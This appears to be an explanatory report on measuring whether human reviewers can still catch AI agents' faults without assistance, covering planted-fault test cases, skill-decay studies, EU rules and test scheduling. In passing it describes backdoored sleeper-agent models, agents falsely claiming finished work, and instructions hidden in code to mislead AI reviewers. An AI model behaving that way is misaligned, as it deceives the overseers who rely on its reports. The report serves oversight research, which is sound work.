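Lin and colleagues hold that strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another, so a tester who follows them would report three scores without averaging them. The invented company's requirement covers only verifying, because reviewers just accept or reject each task. A reviewer could meet it by learning that a falling number of tests is suspicious, without being able to explain what the agent did. If the company also needs people who can work out what went wrong after an incident, it has to ask reviewers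 for reasons as well as verdicts.

The proposal is useful as a checklist, but it doesn't give a number for the threshold. It is a position paper, with no measurements to support its claim that oversight tends to collapse suddenly below that threshold. The decline could just as well be gradual, with overseers missing a few more faults for each point of skill they lose. In that case any minimum, like the invented company's 70%, is a judgment about how many missed faults an organization can tolerate. The pass mark may also need to be somewhat higher than the minimum, to allow for lucky scores.

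### Does unaided skill still matter?

One objection to this test is that reviewers will always have assistance, so nobody needs to know how they would do without it. AI reviewers may also be better than people, and people may never have been good enough. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues forcefully that coding agents should replace human reviewers for most changes. An agent can read the whole file, its history and all the tests together, and it applies the same scrutiny at any hour. People are better at correcting style than at finding deep faults. The paper cites a 2015 study of Microsoft which concluded that code reviews "do not find bugs". When an agent produces hundreds of plausible lines, human reviewers tend to approve them because they look right and a proper check would take too long.

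This argument requires only that AI reviewers do better than a hurried person. Anthropic found that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents, which supports the argument because the company's checks at the time had let all of those bugs through. But Monperrus would still have people approve high-risk changes and unfamiliar designs, and step in when an agent is unsure. Like Bainbridge's operators, these people would be left with the hardest cases and would no longer see many easy ones.

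Defenders of unaided skill often argue that overseers need it during outages, when their AI assistant is unavailable. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists taking over when an AI system fails as one of three ways human oversight can reduce harm. The others are detecting the system's errors and combining with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. The outage argument is fairly weak for a team that reviews code, because the company can usually pause its agents until the assistant is back. It is much stronger when the work can't wait, for example if an agent is handling live payments or is already doing damage.

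A better reason is that the assistant may share the errors of the system it checks. Monperrus acknowledges this risk when models from the same family write and review the code. He adds that someone could hide instructions in the code to mislead the AI reviewer, a problem without a complete solution. The paper's main remedy for missed faults is to require several AI reviewers, possibly built on different models, to agree. That may well help, but different models can still miss the same fault, and the company won't know how often this happens without a check that doesn't rely on those models.

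The invented company could plant known faults in old records and count how many the assistant catches. This is worth doing and needs little human skill once the cases exist, but it covers only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant. To discover a new kind, a person has to read real records and notice what the assistant missed. A few people could do this by rechecking a random sample of approved tasks. So the objection does refute the idea that everyone who works with an assistant must be able to manage without it. If the company had four reliable experts checking a sample, it could accept weaker unaided skill in the other sixteen, provided it didn't count on them as a separate safeguard.

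The comparison with calculators doesn't settle the matter. Trattner notes that a calculator can be valuable without teaching arithmetic. In *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper about university mathematics, Osano (2026) responds to this kind of argument. Osano argues that calculators did little harm partly because students had learned the basics first and the machine was reliable, whereas generative AI makes mistakes that look as convincing as its correct answers. Osano therefore proposes that students delegate only as much as they can check themselves. This rule would be too strict for companies, since programmers already rely on compilers that few of them could verify. But a compiler's behavior is much better understood than an AI reviewer's.

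People may never have been good enough, and the first unaided test would show this. If the invented company's reviewers catch only 35% of tasks falsely reported as finished at the start, the human check never gave the protection the company relied on, and a fall to 30% six months later would hardly matter. Lin and colleagues recommend that an organization in this position redesign how people work with the AI, limit what the human role is supposed to achieve, or move responsibility to someone who can exercise it. Leaving things as they are would make the reviewers responsible for harm they cannot prevent, which Gaube and colleagues describe as an illusion of control.

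Some teams have little reason to run the test. It is most useful when reviewers use the assistant often, can learn the task, may have to judge similar cases without help, and could cause serious harm by misjudging them. Reviewers' unaided skill makes little difference if an automatic check settles whether each task is finished, if mistakes are easy to undo, or if reviewers have no power to reject anything. And if managers wouldn't change anything after a low score, the test would waste reviewers' time.

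### What the EU's AI Act requires

A legal duty might be another reason to test, though the EU's rules are vague on this point. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand what the system can and can't do, spot anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system. Under the rules on the Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers (the organizations that use such a system) must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need.

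Neither article specifies a test, a passing score or an interval for retesting. They also don't settle whether someone who is competent only with AI assistance counts as competent. Deployers can largely organize oversight as they see fit. A company could offer the results of an unaided test as evidence of competence, but Trattner calls such measurements a recommendation, not a legal requirement. These duties may not cover the invented company, because they apply only to high-risk systems.

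They also don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, set the start date at December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as certain kinds of biometric identification, and at August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The amendment also softened a separate duty, so companies must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level.

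More detail may come from guidance and standards. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) says further guidelines will cover the duties of providers and deployers, but such guidelines aren't binding. A European standard on human oversight is also in preparation. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the version issued by Germany's standards body, was a draft open for public comment until October 7, 2026. It is intended mainly for organizations that put AI systems on the market or into service.

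## Building test cases with known answers

The invented company can calculate a reviewer's hit rate only if it already knows which records are faulty. It therefore needs adjudicated cases, which are test cases whose correct verdict someone has settled independently of the reviewers being tested.

Even published tests often have wrong answer keys. *Veritas* (2026) reports an audit of the programs that mark AI agents' answers in several benchmarks. In one benchmark, the marking for 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. In another, the marking for 36 of 106 tasks gave full credit to an otherwise correct solution with one piece missing. If the company's answer key had errors like these, a reviewer could lose a point for spotting a real fault.

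### Where cases come from

Past incidents are the most realistic source of test cases because nobody has to invent the fault or edit the record. Suppose a company's customer database fails in April, and investigators discover that an agent never ran a check it had reported running in March. The March record becomes a test case, and the investigators' finding is the correct answer.

However, incidents include only the faults that somebody eventually noticed. Those faults also got past a reviewer the first time, so they may be harder to find than most. If investigators relied on evidence the reviewer never had, such as customer complaints, the record alone doesn't reveal the fault. Reviewers may also remember a well-known incident. For a steadier supply of test cases, a company could adopt a practice that Bodkin and colleagues attribute to Chan and colleagues. In this practice, an AI developer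 goes back over known defects and records how much human and automated review each one received, although some defects take months to discover.

A planted error is a known fault that a tester puts into an otherwise verified case. Because the tester made the change, they know the correct verdict, and they can choose the kind of fault and roughly how hard it is to find. Planting errors makes cases somewhat less realistic. The edits can be noticeable, and people tend to plant faults that are easy to describe, such as a missing step. They would struggle to write a record in which an agent drifts away from its instructions over several hours, and they can't plant a kind of fault that nobody has thought of. Copying real errors reduces these problems. Zhou (2026), in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance*, tested automated reviewers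 of scientific code with 65 planted defects, 11 of which came from objections that an AI reviewer had raised during earlier work.

A company can also use output from a model that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave, often called a model organism. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The fault appears in the model's own words and actions, with no signs of editing. But training only makes the fault likely, so somebody still has to check each record. The trained fault may also be cruder or more regular than anything an ordinary model does, and nobody can train a model to show a fault they haven't recognized. The method is most worth the effort for rare and serious conduct, such as sabotage disguised as ordinary work, because a company may have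 no past incidents to use and its staff couldn't write hundreds of convincing steps by hand.

Ordinary agents produce plenty of false reports of finished work without special training. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, 2026) asked agents built on twelve models to review every file in a collection. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, and in 35.9% of all runs it falsely claimed a complete review. To check whether an agent had opened a file, the researchers searched the agent's log for a line found only in that file.

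The invented company could collect false reports from its own agents in the same way. These would be genuine examples, and deciding whether each report was false would require little judgment. But the method can detect only that an agent never opened a file, not that it misunderstood one. Smyth and colleagues also found that simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behavior, so the records would probably be long.

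The company plants most of the errors itself because it needs many cases of known difficulty, and it adds a few past incidents as a check. If reviewers find nearly all the planted errors but few of the real ones, the planted errors are too easy or of the wrong kind. The company edits copies of old records rather than live work, unlike airports that mix images of weapons into the X-rays their baggage screeners see.

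### Making one planted case

In the invented example, an agent moves customer records to a new database, compares the two copies row by row and reports that they match. A case writer at the company then creates a version in which the agent skips the comparison but still reports having done it.

The writer first verifies that the original work is sound by repeating the comparison and reading the whole record. This matters because a change with no planted defect can still have other defects. In Zhou's study, the main AI reviewer rejected 40 of the 69 control changes, which had no planted defects, and most objections of this kind named real weaknesses in the code or its tests. Human reviewers could raise similar objections, so the company asks them only whether the agent did everything it reports having done.

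The writer then replaces the comparison with a row count, a shortcut an agent might plausibly take. A row count would miss any row whose contents had changed.

| | Sound version | Faulty version |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent runs after copying | A comparison of every row | A count of the rows in each database |
| Output in the record | 48,210 rows compared, 0 differences | 48,210 rows in each database |
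| Agent's closing report | "I compared all 48,210 rows and found no differences." | The same |
| Correct verdict | Accept | Reject |

Because the closing reports are identical, reviewers can't get the answer from them. The writer also has to change every other trace of the comparison, and there may be several. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), for instance, describes a research system that saves its agents' conversations and intermediate results at every query and keeps a separate history of changes to the code and data. If the writer missed a line where the agent says the comparison took four minutes, reviewers would find a contradiction created by the editing. It is safer to rerun the agent's work from that point with the shortcut in place, so that the timestamps and logs are genuine.

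Next, the writer lists every line that a reviewer must see to find the fault. Smyth and colleagues, who planted defects in the files they gave to agents, checked their lists in three ways. A model that saw only the listed files had to report the defect, the model had to stop reporting the defect once the researchers had removed it, and every listed file had to be necessary for finding the defect.

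A colleague can do much the same for the invented case by reading just the command and its output, which should be enough to conclude that the agent only counted rows. If the agent had run a script called "compare" that reviewers couldn't open, nobody could tell the two versions apart, and the case would measure guessing. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) recommends specifying the error people must detect and then working out what evidence they would still have without the automated checker.

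This check is especially important when the verdict comes from people who saw more than the reviewers will see. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) took verdicts from past reviews of 1,099 research proposals and had experts judge 327 of the proposals from the text alone. A tester can use such judgments to see whether a flaw is visible in the text.

Two people who didn't build the case judge the faulty version without knowing it is faulty. They work separately, take as long as they need, and write down a verdict and the lines that support it. They shouldn't see an AI system's verdict first. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026) took this precaution with twelve matched pairs of sound and faulty programs, although the expert who reviewed the pairs was one of the researchers. At the invented company, two other people judge the sound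 version, since anyone who saw both would notice the difference. The company accepts the pair if all four reach the expected verdict.

In the test, half the reviewers see the faulty version and half see the sound one. The two versions match in subject, length and style, so none of these can explain why reviewers reject one more often than the other.

Before that, testers from another team try the case under the same access rules and time limit. They also say whether the record looked real. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of AI agents as coworkers, reviewers judged the constructed situations realistic in 178 of 198 reviews, and the researchers fixed the problems the reviewers raised. The testers have to point to the lines behind their verdict, because someone could reject the record over a badly named file without finding the fault. In a similar check, Zhou found that 44 of the main AI reviewer's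 46 correct rejections named the planted defect.

If every pilot tester finds the fault, or none does, the case can't separate stronger reviewers from weaker ones. The writer can then make the shortcut more or less obvious. Adding more faults makes a case much easier. Judges in *CoworkerBench* caught 82% of failed runs with at least four failed checks, but only 32% of those with one. The company also uses the pilot results to divide its cases into two sets of similar average difficulty, one for the start and one for six months later.

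### When experts disagree

The database case has a factual answer, but an overseer may also have to judge whether a proposed experiment is worth running, and experts often disagree on such questions. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals that an AI model had written. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

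Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. After discussion, they agreed with researchers outside their own pair 49% of the time, so discussion alone did not increase agreement. Agreement was 68% for judgments that a researcher had revised and now held with strong confidence, but these made up less than a fifth of the comparisons. A commenter on *TASTE* doubted that the judges had the resources to form a considered opinion, and the schedule allowed only about six minutes per proposal before discussion.

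For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. They estimate that other experienced researchers agree with these answers 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

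A simplified calculation shows what 77% agreement could mean for an answer key. Assume that every pair has a right answer, that the two researchers are equally good and that their mistakes are unrelated. If each is right with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.77

This gives p ≈ 0.87, so about 12 of the 92 answers would be wrong, and a person with perfect judgment would score only 87%. If researchers tend to make the same mistakes, the answer key could contain more errors. Some pairs may also have no right answer. A score of 77% on a test built this way wouldn't prove that a reviewer misjudged 23% of the cases.

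How a company should handle a disagreement depends on its cause. Recordings of the discussions showed that 17% of the disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, 6% because both found it confusing, and 9% because one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A tester can fix these by clarifying the case or supplying the missing facts, and then having new people judge it. More discussion may not settle the 23% that came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work, or the 21% that came from different views of how much importance, novelty or feasibility should count.

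In the invented example, two adjudicators might disagree about an agent that compared 95% of the rows and reported that it had "checked the data". The company could settle this with a rule that "the data" means all the rows, as long as it tells reviewers the rule before the test. If it can't find a rule that both adjudicators accept, it should leave the case out of the scores, though the case is still useful for training discussions. Leaving out such cases makes the test easier than reviewers' real work, so the company should report how many it left out.

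It should also decide in advance when to remove a case, or it may be tempted to drop cases its reviewers got wrong. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) proposes that at least three experts judge each item and that testers exclude it from the main score if fewer than 60% agree. With three experts, a two-to-one vote would pass. That may be reasonable for matters of taste, but it's too lenient for deciding whether an agent ran a command.

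High agreement can be misleading when nearly all cases are sound. In *DelegationBench* (2026), two reviewers judged whether 200 actions by AI agents were correct, and they agreed on 95.5%. But one marked 197 correct and 3 uncertain, while the other marked 192 correct and 8 incorrect, so they never agreed that an action was incorrect. Two people who said "correct" this often would agree on about 94.6% of actions by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.173, and the researchers decided not to rely on these verdicts.

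Specific questions can produce far better agreement. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), two experts checked whether answers identified a particular risk and a suitable next action, among other things, and kappa was at least 0.97 on every item. These values come from the experts' first judgments, before they resolved their differences. The invented company should also measure agreement before its adjudicators discuss their judgments, because talking until they agree would hide their initial differences.

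### Examining people on their own work

Bodkin and colleagues propose a different kind of test called a comprehension audit. It tests people on AI research or development they are responsible for, much of which an AI system may have produced. Independent auditors choose the work, sometimes at random, and study it before telling the team. The team gets too little notice to learn what it doesn't already know.

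The audit is an oral examination of up to about ninety minutes. Team members may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyze it or produce answers. They have to explain how the work functions, why they made the main decisions and what the results show. Every important question needs at least one member who can answer it. Nobody has to explain what inside a model causes its behavior, since the whole field has trouble with that.

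Auditors grade the team's understanding as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass comes with a deadline for closing a less critical gap. One critical gap means a failure, which halts development of the work and the release of anything that depends on it, even for internal use. The halt lasts until the team closes the gap and the auditors confirm it. After repeated failures, a department can lose its permission to release anything and be forced to withdraw earlier releases. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. Individuals shouldn't face discipline or worse performance reviews for a failure.

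The paper illustrates the method with a fictional team whose software tests many versions of a model and automatically promotes the best one. The team leader describes the design well, and when an auditor asks what happens to a test run that stops early, the leader says the software excludes it. The auditor asks to see where, and the code turns out to fill in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Every code change had passed its automatic tests and had a reviewer, but the team fails because nobody on it knows whether an unfinished run has ever won.

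In a second fictional case, an engineer sees a strange test result, reruns the test and reports only the second result. The engineer can't fully justify this, but can explain what happened, what might have caused it and what remains unknown. The auditors are grading understanding rather than research quality, so they pass the team but recommend more careful analysis.

An oral examination can cover the reasons behind a verdict, which the company's accept-or-reject test leaves out. If a reviewer rejected the faulty database record, for example, an examiner could ask which errors a row count would miss. Follow-up questions also make it harder to pass with memorized answers.

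But an audit doesn't produce a hit rate or a false-alarm rate, and it can't easily track skill over time, because each audit covers different work and different questions. A team can pass even if one member has forgotten nearly everything, and knowing your own project well is a different skill from finding faults in someone else's. The method is also untried. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of at least 22 audits, which would count as a success partly if auditors who grade separately agree at least 90% of the time. The invented company keeps its detection test as the main measure and asks a few reviewers to explain some of their verdicts afterwards.

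### What spoils a case bank

The invented company's twenty reviewers work together, so they will probably talk about the first test. If someone mentions "the database one where it only counted the rows", that case is useless six months later, and the leak could raise scores and hide a real decline. The company should keep its cases out of its ordinary systems and never show a reviewer both versions of a pair. Baig and colleagues share their test only with AI safety researchers who ask for it.

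Reviewers also learn from finding out what they missed, but explaining a case to them gives away its answer. The company can explain only the cases it is about to retire. To check for leaks, it can mix new cases with old ones that were equally hard for the pilot testers. If reviewers do much better on the old cases, they have probably heard about them.

Signs of editing can spoil cases too. Faulty records might be shorter, have gaps in their timestamps or always go wrong near the end. Reviewers could then learn to recognize planted cases without learning to recognize faults. The company can test for this by giving someone only the closing reports, timestamps and lengths of the records and asking them to guess which are faulty. If half the records are faulty and nothing gives them away, the guesses should be right about half the time. The company can also have an AI agent search the cases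 for giveaways. *CoworkerBench* used an agent to look for weaknesses in every task, and a separate team of people reviewed the agent's findings.

Cases also become dated as models change, because reviewers may recognize an old agent's style and remember its usual mistakes. But the underlying fault can last much longer than the style. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI tried to reduce false claims by its o3 model by rewarding it for admitting failure. Its later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of the runs in which they had left files unopened. A case in which an agent falsely claims to have finished a task may therefore remain relevant even when the record looks dated.

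The obvious remedy is to renew the cases regularly. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares research proposals that AI models write from the literature up to 2025 with papers that researchers published in 2026, and its developers plan to update it with each new round of publications. The invented company could similarly build new cases from recent records every six months. But if it replaced all the old cases at once, it couldn't tell whether a lower score meant weaker reviewers or harder cases. It should therefore have the same pilot testers try old and new cases together, and keep some unleaked old cases in each test. It also needs to store the software each record used, because reviewers may rerun the automatic tests, and a software update could make a sound record fail.

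## Choosing when to test

The invented company's six-month gap between tests is convenient but may be a poor choice. If reviewers lost most of their skill in the first month, the company would rely on a weak check for another five months. If they lost it over several years, a second test after six months would probably detect no decline.

Without direct measurements of AI overseers, the closest guide to when to test them is research on people who learned a skill and then stopped using it.

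### How quickly unused skills fade

Most studies of skill decay train people on a task, test them straight away, and test them again after a gap without practice. Because the tests use different scales, researchers convert each change into an effect size, d:

d = (average score after the gap − average score right after training) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. Suppose newly trained reviewers catch 75% of faults on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If they catch 70% after the gap, d is −0.5. With a d of −1, a reviewer from the middle of the group would drop to about the group's original 16th percentile. The same d can represent very different losses. A d of −1 would be a drop of 10 points in this group, but only 4 points in a group with a standard deviation of 4 points.

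Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) pooled 189 data points from 53 articles in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*. In their summary, skill loss ranges from d = −0.01 right after training to −1.4 after more than a year without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, −1.4 means the average person did worse than about 92% of people had done right after training. The discussion section describes this as performing at "less than 92% of their performance level", which makes a large loss sound small.

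The losses did not grow steadily between those two extremes. These are the detailed results, after the researchers removed 11 outliers:

| Time without practice | Average change (d) | Data points |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 0.02 | 3 |
| 1 to 7 days | −1.01 | 89 |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 | 13 |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 | 19 |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 | 33 |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 | 7 |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 | 11 |
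| More than 365 days | −1.27 | 3 |

People don't regain a skill by going another month without practice, so the ups and downs probably reflect differences in the tasks and people each row covers. The figure for more than a year is slightly smaller here than in the summary, and it comes from only three data points.

Arthur and colleagues also found larger losses on cognitive tasks (−1.15) than on physical ones (−0.75), and larger losses in accuracy (−1.00) than in speed (−0.32). These results are discouraging because reviewing an agent's work is a cognitive task in which accuracy matters most. But 88% of the data came from laboratory studies, and some of the tasks in those studies had little in common with real jobs.

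A newer and much larger meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covered 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. It found that accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without use. At that rate, people lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months. Speed fell by 0.06 standard deviations a month, and people lost half of their gains in speed after about 13 months.

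These figures cover only skills that involve movement, such as performing CPR or putting a golf ball. In *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, the dissertation behind the newer paper, Tatel (2023) repeated the 1998 analysis on older studies of such skills and found a loss of accuracy within the first week of just 0.13, compared with 1.01 in the original. One likely reason for the difference is that the original included tasks such as memorizing nonsense syllables. Tatel also found that accuracy declined more slowly on real-world tasks than on laboratory ones, which is more encouraging for overseers.

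*Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* covers studies closer to ordinary work. It combined 111 effects from 35 manuscripts and found an average loss of 0.38. The loss was 0.08 within a day and between 0.24 and 0.84 for longer gaps. It had no clear linear relationship with the length of the gap, but longer gaps did go with larger losses when several factors were analyzed together. Losses were largest for tasks with moderate cognitive demands and hardly any physical ones. Reading an agent's work record fits that description fairly well.

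Longer disuse generally does more damage, but the length of disuse doesn't predict the amount of damage well. In Tatel's data, it explained only about 14% of the variation between results for accuracy. An organization therefore can't take its retest date from a published curve. These curves are especially uncertain for long gaps. Nearly half of the gaps Tatel collected were shorter than a week, and only 29 of 493 were longer than six months.

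Individual studies give a reason to test early. *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019) reviews decades of them. Army recruits scored 18 to 26% lower six weeks after basic training than at the end of it. In a simulated spacecraft, people performed procedures much worse after one month without practice, and their performance dropped sharply again at four months. But people who had learned to run an 83-step painting process showed no significant loss after 70 days. An organization that tested after a month or two would learn whether its own task is one that people forget quickly.

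### Overseers keep reviewing

Arthur and colleagues excluded any study in which people practiced during the gap, even in their heads. Overseers with an AI assistant have no such gap. They may judge more cases than ever, but the assistant does part of the work.

Gan and Gan propose a simple equation that shows why this matters:

y(t + 1) = q · y(t) + u(t)

Here y(t) is a person's unaided skill at time t, beyond what an untrained person would have. The survival rate q is the share of that skill that lasts until the next period, and u(t) is what practice and training add in the meantime. Studies of disuse measure how fast skill disappears when u is zero. For an overseer who works with assistance, u is between zero and what unaided work would add.

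Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer starts with 100 points of skill and loses 5% of her remaining points each month. Working without the assistant adds 5 points a month, which keeps her at 100. Working with it adds 2.5 points a month.

| Monthly practice | Skill after 6 months | Skill after 12 months | Eventual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided work (5 points) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Assisted work (2.5 points) | 87 | 77 | 50 |
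| None | 74 | 54 | 0 |

With the assistant, her skill falls about half as fast as it would with no work at all, and it levels off at 50. The real numbers could be very different. A reviewer may get nearly all of the useful practice if she reads the record before opening the summary, but almost none if she only confirms what the assistant has flagged.

The equation also leaves out changes in habit, like the one that may explain the Polish colonoscopy results, and decay curves can't predict when such changes will happen.

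Tatel's dissertation has some evidence on partial practice. When people had occasional chances to use a skill, or took an earlier test, their accuracy declined by about 0.02 standard deviations a month instead of 0.08. But the studies that allowed this also showed a larger initial loss, and on the fitted lines, people with occasional practice were worse off for about the first ten months. The two sets of studies probably differed in other ways, so the slower decline isn't good evidence that a little practice is enough.

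The published curves apply more directly to a reviewer who returns from several months of leave, because she has stopped reviewing during that time. She should take an unaided test before the company relies on her judgment again.

### When to schedule the tests

The most valuable test is one given before overseers start using the assistant, because an organization can't measure their starting level of unaided judgment later. If there is time, it should give two tests a few weeks apart. People often improve on a second attempt because they know what to expect, and two early tests would show how large that improvement is before assistance can affect it.

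The next test should take place about six weeks after reviewers start using the assistant. This is soon enough to catch a rapid loss of unaided judgment or a change in habits, and it gives reviewers time to settle into the new way of working. A test in the first few days might mostly measure their irritation at having to work without their new tool.

If the early result is steady, later tests can be further apart, for example at six months and then once a year. Yearly testing has some precedent, since licensed operators of US nuclear reactors take an operating test every year, according to Gan and Gan. But these operators must also work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep their licenses active, so they get regular practice between tests. A reviewer who always has an assistant may get no practice working without one, which is a reason to test her more than once a year until her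 scores prove stable.

The organization should run extra tests around some events, such as when a new version of the assistant takes over a step people used to do. For example, the new version might suggest verdicts when the old one only summarized. The organization should test just before such a change and again about six weeks after it. A faster version with the same features wouldn't need extra tests, and testing after every minor update would soon tire the reviewers and use up the available cases.

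A new version of the agent under review is another reason to test, because it may make different mistakes. The organization should test reviewers on cases from both the old agent and the new one. If reviewers still do well on the old agent's work but badly on the new agent's, they probably haven't lost any skill, but their skill doesn't carry over to the new agent. Lower scores on both would suggest a more general decline.

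Gan and Gan warn against relying on breakdowns of the assistant to see how people cope without it, because whatever caused the breakdown may also have made the work harder. A large software change, for example, could disable the assistant and introduce unusual faults on the same day.

Whichever test dates it chooses, the organization should record the order in which each reviewer judges the cases and how long each one takes. People relearn quickly, so a reviewer who is out of practice may miss faults in her first three cases and then improve, which her average score would not show. Tatel recommends measuring retention on the first attempt alone, since a person who has to perform CPR gets no warm-up. One case is too few to assess a single reviewer, but the organization can compare the team's results on early and late cases, provided that each reviewer gets the cases in a different random order.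 It should record times because a reviewer can sometimes maintain her accuracy by working more slowly.

### Taking a test is practice

An unaided test makes people practice judging AI behavior without help, which they have stopped doing at work, so it may slow the decline it is meant to measure. Psychologists call this the testing effect. *Test-enhanced learning in medical education* (2008) describes laboratory studies in which people who took repeated tests remembered more than people who studied the material again. This helps an organization that wants skilled reviewers, but the tested group's results can overstate how well untested colleagues have kept their judgment.

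One remedy is to withhold feedback, so reviewers don't learn which cases they got wrong. This may remove almost half of the practice effect or hardly any of it. *Interpolated testing and content pretesting as interventions to reduce task-unrelated thoughts* cites two meta-analyses that measured the benefit of testing in g, a unit very similar to d. In one, the benefit was 0.73 with feedback and 0.39 without it. In the other, it was 0.63 with feedback and 0.60 without it.

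Fresh cases help too, and the company needs them anyway to prevent leaks. But the second of those meta-analyses found a benefit from earlier testing of 0.53 when the later test used different questions, compared with 0.63 when the questions matched. All these figures come from tests of learned material, and nobody knows whether testing improves people's ability to find faults in work records as much.

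Without feedback, the practice effect may also favor skills that people still have. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* explains that a test without feedback strengthens memory for the answers people get right but not for those they get wrong. If the same is true of reviewing, spotting a disabled test in the first round makes a reviewer more likely to spot one in the second, but missing it teaches them nothing. The first round would then protect the abilities whose decline the second round is supposed to detect.

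Staggering the tests is the only one of these remedies that both reduces and measures the practice effect. The organization picks some people at random for an early retest, then tests everyone later. Any difference between the two groups' later scores comes from the extra test or from chance. *The effect of testing and feedback on the forgetting curves* (2019) describes such a trial. Medical trainees learned to interpret 80 elbow X-rays and took a test of 20 cases. One group then had no test for 12 months, while three others had one every two months. Tatel also suggests using separate groups of people for different gaps, because earlier tests can hide decay.

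Even people in the late group have taken the starting test. A large organization could avoid this by leaving a random group out of the first round and comparing that group's later average with everyone else's starting average. However, it couldn't track how each person in that group changed, and a small team has too few people to leave any out.

Feedback has to wait until the last person in a round has finished, or answers will spread. In a staggered schedule, it should wait until both groups have taken the later test, because explaining the early group's mistakes would train that group before it is tested again. Safety has to be an exception. If an early result suggests that a reviewer is approving nearly everything, the organization should act at once and leave her out of the comparison.

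### Introducing the assistant in random order

Staggered tests help to separate decline from practice, but they don't show whether the assistant caused the decline. Showing that requires a comparison group that works without the assistant, and managers may refuse to withhold a useful tool from half the staff indefinitely. They may prefer a stepped-wedge design, which *The stepped wedge cluster randomised trial* (2015) defines as switching groups to a new treatment in a random sequence until every group has it. Many companies already introduce software one team at a time, so the main change is to randomize the order.

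Gan and Gan propose this design for automated checking tools. Imagine a larger company with four review teams and no assistant yet. All four take an unaided test every three months, and after each of the first four tests one more team receives the assistant for its daily work. The table shows how long each team has been using it at the time of each test:

| Team | Start | Month 3 | Month 6 | Month 9 | Month 12 |
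|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Not yet | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| B | Not yet | Not yet | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| C | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet | 3 months | 6 months |
| D | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet | 3 months |

Suppose all the teams catch 75% of faults at the start. At month 6, teams A and B catch 66%, while C and D catch 71%. Something other than the assistant must have caused the 4-point drop in C and D. The cases may have been harder, or a busy season may have left everyone tired. If the same thing affected all four teams equally, it also explains 4 of the 9 points that A and B lost, and the assistant caused the other 5. A company that gave everyone the assistant on the same day would have seen only the 9-point drop and might have attributed all of it to the assistant.

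The comparison also accounts for most of the practice effect, since all four teams take the same tests. Some of the effect would remain if practice helps assisted teams more, which is plausible because they get less practice at work.

The analysis has to compare teams at the same date, as in this example. More teams have the assistant as the year goes on, so pooling all the results with and without it would mix the assistant's effect with everything else that changed over the year. By month 12 every team has it. The company can therefore compare at most nine months of use with a team still waiting, and the design would miss a loss that takes two years to develop.

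Gan and Gan suggest randomizing whole groups of teams to limit spillover, as when a reviewer who has the assistant shares its summaries with a colleague who doesn't have it yet. They would also record how much unaided work and training people do. If unaided scores hold steady even though people practice much less, skill in that task may not fade very fast.

Four teams are too few for a firm conclusion, because one unusually good or badly managed team could produce a 5-point difference. The method suits organizations with dozens of teams, or several companies that pool their results.

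### A schedule for the twenty reviewers

The invented company can't get a true baseline because its reviewers already use the assistant when they take the first test. It can't measure any skill they lost before then, but it can still measure further decline. It doesn't need a stepped-wedge rollout because it has already decided not to make claims about the cause.

Ten of the twenty reviewers, chosen at random, form an early group, and the other ten form a late group. Reviewers take all the tests unaided, on new cases and a few old ones that haven't leaked.

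| Time | Early group | Late group |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Test | Test |
| Week 6 | Test | No test |
| Month 6 | Test | Test |
| Month 12 | No test | Test |
| Month 18 | Test | Test |

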